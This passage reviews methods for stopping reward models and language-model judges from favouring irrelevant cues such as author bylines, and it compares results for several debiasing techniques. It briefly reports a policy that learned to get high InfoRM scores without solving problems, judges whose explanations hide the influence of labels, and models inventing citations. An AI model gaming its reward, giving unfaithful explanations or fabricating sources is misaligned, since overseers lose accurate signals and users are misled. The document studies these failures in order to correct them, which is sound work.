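Here m is the cardiologist's lead. The loss is 0.724 at the current lead of 0.5 and reaches its minimum of 0.693 when m is zero. Training pushes the lead towards zero with a strength of sigmoid(m) − 0.5, which is the predicted preference minus 50%, or 0.12 at the current lead. If a single weight produced the whole byline effect, one training step with a learning rate of 1 would cut the lead from 0.50 to 0.38. The push weakens as the lead shrinks and reverses if the student's copy scores higher, so training settles where the scores are equal.

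Both entries are necessary. If the student's copy were always the winner, the loss would keep falling as the model scored that copy further above the other, and the model would learn to prefer students.

Ties also have less effect when the rest of the data favour a label. Suppose the ordinary data include pairs of equally good answers in which raters chose the cardiologist's 62% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 0.49. With one tie for each such pair, the best fit is halfway between 62% and 50%, at 56%, and the lead falls to 0.24. With three ties for each pair, it falls to 0.12. Removing the bylines from the ordinary pairs first is more efficient, because those pairs no longer teach the model to favour the cardiologist's byline.

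### Choosing the most useful ties

Every tie adds computation to training, and the model learns nothing from a tie whose two answers it already scores equally. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) therefore train once without ties, measure the gap between the model's scores for the two answers in each candidate tie, and keep the ties with the largest gaps. They then train again from the start with these ties included. They prove that, in a simplified mathematical model, this choice gives the largest expected reduction in reliance on irrelevant features of any method that uses only the score gaps.

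They tested the method on a language model with about a billion parameters, which they trained directly on preference judgements without a separate reward model. In one task, the model had to recommend one of two hotels. The better choice depended on price, distance and star rating, along with some random variation. Seven other fields, such as the age of the building, went with better hotels in the training data and with worse ones in the test. With 500 selected ties, the model chose correctly 92.1% of the time, compared with 74.6% for 500 ties picked at random. In a second task, safe answers usually had more emojis during training and fewer in the test. Selecting the ties raised accuracy from 59.3% to 68.4%.

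One of the seven hotel fields, the tier of the hotel's chain, is a kind of brand label, but the experiment changed all seven together, so it gives no separate result for anything like a source label. Moya and colleagues also assume that reliable ties already exist. Ties are easy to build for a byline, which software can swap without changing the answer, but difficult for a feature like jargon, because replacing a technical term can change the answer's meaning.

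### Discounting examples and adding penalties

*DynaCF* uses altered copies of answers too, but only to find out which preference judgements to trust less. Its sensitivity score, s, is the change in the preferred answer's lead plus a penalty if it loses the lead. This score sets how much the original pair counts in the loss:

weight = the larger of 0.1 and 1 − s

Applied to bylines, the method would compare an answer's lead with and without its byline. For example, a cardiologist's answer might lead the other answer by 0.8 with the byline and by 0.3 without it. The sensitivity would be the difference, 0.5, so the pair would count half as much as usual. If the answer would not win without the byline, the pair would count even less.

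The experiments covered features such as formatting, length and tone, but not source labels. On the hardest comparisons in RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, the method raised a 4-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy from 41.3% to 50.0%, which is no better than guessing, and an 8-billion-parameter model's from 49.8% to 54.4%. Accuracy on the easiest comparisons hardly changed.

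Setting the weights once, from measurements made before training, gave the smaller model an overall accuracy of 66.4%, lower than the 69.0% it reached with no correction. Updating the weights throughout training gave 73.1%. Before training, a reward model doesn't yet depend on the cues that will later mislead it, so measurements made then reduce the weight of the wrong examples.

Discounting weakens a biased lesson but doesn't teach the opposite one, so it probably does little about preferences from pretraining. Bharadwaj and colleagues teach the opposite lesson by adding pairs in which the preferred answer beats a version of the rejected answer that has extra jargon, vagueness or another unwanted feature. They mix these pairs with ordinary examples. This reduced the reward models' excess preference for all five features studied, most for jargon and vagueness.

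Zhou and colleagues use a similar method and report that it reduces bias while largely preserving accuracy. They base it on the biases listed in JudgeBiasBench, which include citations and statements of gender and race, so their work is closer to source labels than the experiments on style are. In both methods, however, the unwanted feature always belongs to the losing answer, which could teach a model to penalize the feature instead of ignoring it.

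### Splitting the representation

The usual reward head reads the network's whole list of numbers, h. Yang and colleagues divide that information into two shorter lists, one meant for whatever determines the raters' choices and one for everything else. The reward head reads only the first list. They call the method CausalRM, and train it with a combined loss:

loss = choice loss + a × size penalty + b × rebuilding error − c × opponent's loss

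The choice loss is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, calculated from the first list. The size penalty limits how much information each list carries. The rebuilding error measures how badly a decoder reconstructs h from both lists, which penalizes discarding information. The opponent is a second reward head trained to predict the raters' choices from the second list. Training adjusts the opponent's weights to improve these predictions and the rest of the network to worsen them. The numbers a, b and c set the balance among the terms.

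Yang and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in a dialogue training set. They then tested the trained models on pairs where the phrase appeared at random in 30% of both preferred and rejected answers. A standard reward model's accuracy was 59.2%, 11.4 points lower than when it was trained on unaltered data. CausalRM's accuracy fell by only 1.7 points, to 70.6%.

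A fixed opening line that usually goes with the better answer is a lot like a byline, although it names no source. The result is a little surprising, because nothing in the loss marks the phrase as irrelevant. The method treats anything that helps predict the raters' choices as relevant, and the phrase did help in the altered data. A byline that raters favoured would help too. Yang and colleagues' result is a good reason to test CausalRM on bylines, but the design doesn't guarantee that it would ignore them.

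### Correcting a finished model

Retraining is expensive, and a developer who uses someone else's reward model may not have its training data. The simplest correction without retraining is to subtract the label's average effect from the score. In the invented audit of 400 responses, the cardiologist's byline added 0.30 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.2. Subtracting 0.30 brings the average effect to zero, so the corrected scores would pass a test of the average. But nearly all of the sensitivity would remain, because the typical size of the effect, ignoring its direction, falls only from 0.99 to 0.96.

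Corrections for length show how such adjustments can also go too far. Shinoda and colleagues compared several on the reward model FsfairX, using RM-Bench:

| Correction | Accuracy when the right answer is more elaborate | Accuracy when the wrong answer is more elaborate | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Fixed penalty per character | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Length effect estimated and subtracted | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
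| CIRM | 89.0% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

A model that ignored style would score about the same in the first two columns. Subtracting the estimated effect of length turned a preference for elaborate answers into a preference for plain ones. Overall accuracy, in the last column, stayed the same and so doesn't show this change.

CIRM is Shinoda and colleagues' method. It identifies neurons, individual numbers inside the network, that rise or fall with a feature such as length or bold type across 500 examples. When the model scores a new answer, CIRM holds those neurons at their median values. It changes fewer than 2% of the neurons and avoids the overcorrection, but it hardly improved FsfairX's accuracy on the hard comparisons. It did reverse FsfairX's ranking of the two answers about autumn leaves, with the correct answer scoring −3.0625 and the one with the invented hormone −3.1250. On a smaller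 reward model, CIRM raised accuracy on the hard comparisons from 45.7% to 47.6%.

Shinoda and colleagues tested only their five style features. To use CIRM on a byline, a developer would first have to add bylines to the 500 examples, because ordinary chatbot answers rarely have them.

BiasReducer leaves the network alone and edits only w, the reward head's weights. In their paper on the method, Liu and colleagues first estimate the direction C in which h tends to change when an answer has more of some attribute. They then reduce the weight that the head gives to that direction:

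new w = w − λ × (w · C) / (C · C) × C

The number λ sets the strength of the edit, and at λ = 1 a change in the direction C no longer affects the score. For example, suppose w is (2, 1) and a byline changes h by (0.3, −0.1). The label effect is 2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.5. With λ = 1, the formula gives new weights of (0.5, 1.5), and the label effect becomes 0.5 × 0.3 − 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.

The edit can also remove something useful. If careful reasoning changes h by (0.4, 0.2), it adds 1.0 to the score before the edit but only 0.5 afterwards, because its direction overlaps with the byline's. With λ = 0.5, careful reasoning adds 0.75, but the byline keeps half of its effect. Liu and colleagues handle this trade-off by choosing the strength that changes scores the most while keeping the loss of accuracy within a fixed limit.

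For each new collection of answers, the method selects the attributes that seem to influence the scores most, without using information about which answers are better. Across five reward models, combining several edits raised accuracy on the hardest RM-Bench comparisons by 8.3 points to 60.8%, and on JudgeBiasBench by 6.9 points to 73.9%. On a third test, where people had preferred the answer with the less attractive style, accuracy rose by 18.0 points but reached only 50.8%. The edits also improved training. A policy trained with one edited reward model wrote answers averaging 285 words, compared with 331 for the unedited version, and another model rated their quality slightly higher.

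The edits targeted length, verbosity, formatting, confidence, hedging, flattery and emojis, but not source labels. Because the method ranks attributes by how much they influence the score, not by whether that influence is justified, it could also remove a label that the developer wanted to keep.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, tested a source label, though on language-model judges rather than reward models. They put "GPT-4:" or "GPT-2:" in front of identical answers, which the judges scored from 1 to 10. They also tested cues such as made-up citations and claims about what most reviewers thought. For each cue, they compared the judge's internal activity with and without it to estimate the direction of the change. Adding that change to the activity for an unlabelled answer reproduced the biased score. Subtracting it from the activity for a labelled answer restored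 the original score. Random changes of the same size had about a tenth of the effect.

This is good evidence that a label acts on a judge through an identifiable internal change. The restoration is less proven as a remedy, because Xu and colleagues tested it on answers whose scores the cue had already lowered by at least two points. Many answers with the same cue showed no shift, and subtracting the same amount from those could push their scores the wrong way. However, the internal activity could help a developer find the affected answers. On three sets of questions that Xu and colleagues had not used for fitting, it distinguished lowered scores from unaffected ones with an AUC of 0.82, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A method that used only the text reached about 0.63.

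### Scoring by explicit criteria

Gaebler and colleagues add up 89 behaviour scores for each response, which shows the reasons for a judgement that a single score would hide. They chose the behaviours from 329 criteria based on Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models. Language models scored each response on every chosen criterion, and the researchers fitted a weight for each criterion to rankings of the same responses.

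One weight fitted to Gemma's rankings wrongly rewarded flattering the user, which the principles discourage. In an ordinary reward model this error would have been hard to find among billions of parameters, but here the researchers could correct it by making the weight negative. They tested the change by asking trained models to rate the same text twice, once after a user said they liked it and once after a user said they disliked it. A stronger penalty for flattery made the two ratings much more similar, even for kinds of text not used in training. Some difference remained, partly because the flattery scores contain errors, and a penalty has no effect on flattery that the scorer misses.

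A developer could add a criterion such as "claims a qualification that nobody has verified" and give it a negative weight. Gaebler and colleagues tested flattery and gender bias, not authorship, so nobody knows how well this would work. The language model that scores the criteria would also read the claim and might give the answer better marks for accuracy or clarity because of it, so the developer should remove the claim before scoring the other criteria.

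### Judges told to correct themselves

A language-model judge can follow instructions, so the simplest remedy is to warn it. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested this on 500 pairs of answers in which the wrong answer had made-up citations and references to institutions, such as a study by "Dr. Smith at MIT", and the right one had none. They compared warning the judge beforehand with a second pass in which it criticised its own verdict and decided again. They also tried criticism from a separate model that other researchers had trained to detect four biases.

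| Judge | Standard prompt | Warning in advance | Judge's own criticism | Separate detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% | 81.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% | 77.6% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% | 61.8% |

The warning worked best for all three judges. Claude got 106 pairs wrong with the standard prompt. The warning fixed 62 of these, and self-criticism only 28. In a typical failure of self-criticism, the judge correctly noted that the citation was invented and the claim false, but still concluded that its verdict was unbiased. Marioriyad and colleagues likewise found that judges almost never mention source labels in their explanations, even when the labels change their choices.

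These figures may overstate how well the warning works. Every citation in the test supported a wrong answer, so a judge that rejected every answer with a citation would have got a perfect score. A fair test also needs citations that support right answers.

*Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026) includes such a check for a different remedy, which uses reinforcement learning to make models resist misleading cues. When a cited authority supported the correct answer, the trained models accepted it 89.3% of the time, compared with 84.7% without the training. So the training didn't make them reject all authorities. It is less certain that the training made them better at using good ones, because the percentages are consistent with a test of 150 questions, in which case the difference is only seven answers.

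Both experiments concerned authorities that supported a claim, and neither varied who had written the answer. In any case, a standard reward model can't follow a warning.

### Checking that a correction worked

The swap test shows whether the byline still changes the score, but a model can pass it by learning to ignore only the wording used in training. If every training tie used "Answer by a consultant cardiologist", the model may still respond to "Written by a heart specialist". Yang and colleagues used the same opening phrase in training and in testing, so their result can't rule this out. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, a separate detector made the judges less accurate in five of nine cases when it was tested on three kinds of bias it hadn't learned to detect. All five cases involved confident wording or formatting. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in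 RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, likewise argue that corrections for one specific bias usually generalise poorly. A developer should therefore keep some wordings and some professions out of training and use them only for the test.

A model can also ignore every byline and still favour features that tend to accompany one, such as vocabulary. If "contraindicated" adds 0.3 to the reward because cardiologists use it, training on ties between bylines doesn't change that 0.3, since both copies in each tie contain the same words. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes how correcting a single bias redirects training pressure towards others. Gaebler and colleagues similarly warn about any behaviour missing from their list of criteria.

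A correction can also do harm that doesn't show up in tests of the reward model. Yang and colleagues compared CausalRM with InfoRM, an earlier method that tries to filter out irrelevant information by limiting how much the model's internal representation can hold. On pairs of mathematical answers, InfoRM was right 66.1% of the time, close to the standard reward model's 67.9%. But a policy trained with InfoRM solved only 48.0% of the problems, down from 66.9% before training, while one trained with the standard model solved 67.8%. The policy had learned to get high scores from InfoRM without solving the problems. This can only be detected by training a policy and checking its answers.

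### When to keep the label

All of these methods aim to stop the model from relying on a cue, which is right only if relying on it is an error. If cardiologists' answers really are better, removing the byline makes the scores less accurate. In the example where their answers are better by 1 on average and the model's reading errors have a variance of 1, the best estimate has an average squared error of 0.50 with the byline and, if cardiologists wrote half of the answers, about 0.56 without it. That small loss of accuracy is worth accepting because it prevents people from raising a score by typing a job title.

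Removing sensitivity to source labels usually has no downside when a developer trains a chatbot, because the same policy writes every candidate answer. If two candidates have different bylines, at least one byline is false. Labels are worth keeping when a system compares texts from different sources, or when an answer relies on facts taken from different sources.

Even then, the label is useful only for claims that the scorer can't check. Suppose two answers each depend on a different claim, one from a source whose past claims were right 95% of the time and the other from a source that was right 70% of the time. If the scorer can't check either claim, the sources' records are good evidence, and they differ by 25 points. Now suppose the scorer can use a fact-checking tool that passes 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones, and both claims pass. The chances that they are true rise to 99.4%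 and 95.5%, a difference of only four points. The source also adds little when the scorer can see the quality directly, such as whether an explanation is clear.

This suggests keeping two scores. A reward model that never sees the label scores the text, and a separate process scores how reliable its sources are. The developer then combines them:

total = text score + k × source reliability

The developer can set k high for medical facts that are hard to check and to zero for poems. The label counts toward the total only once, and openly, whereas the shopper counted the price of the wine twice.

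*Cited but Not Verified* (2026) applies part of this idea to AI systems that write research reports with citations. Its language-model judges check whether the content of a cited source supports the claim, instead of rating the response as a whole. The researchers give the judges specific factual criteria and use human reviewers to calibrate them.

The reliability score has to come from checking the sources, not from how the text describes them. Naboulsi points out that an invented citation looks as well supported as a real one to an evaluator who doesn't look it up, and most training and evaluation systems don't, because checking takes a lot of resources. Invented citations are also common. Naboulsi cites earlier measurements of 18% for GPT-4's academic references and 17% to 33% for commercial legal research tools that can retrieve documents, although newer models invent fewer.

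A cardiologist's record on heart medicines is weak evidence of how good their legal advice is, so the developer needs a separate record for each source on each subject. The people who judged the past claims should also not have known who made them. If they saw the bylines and judged cardiologists more leniently, the record will contain the bias that the developer is trying to remove.
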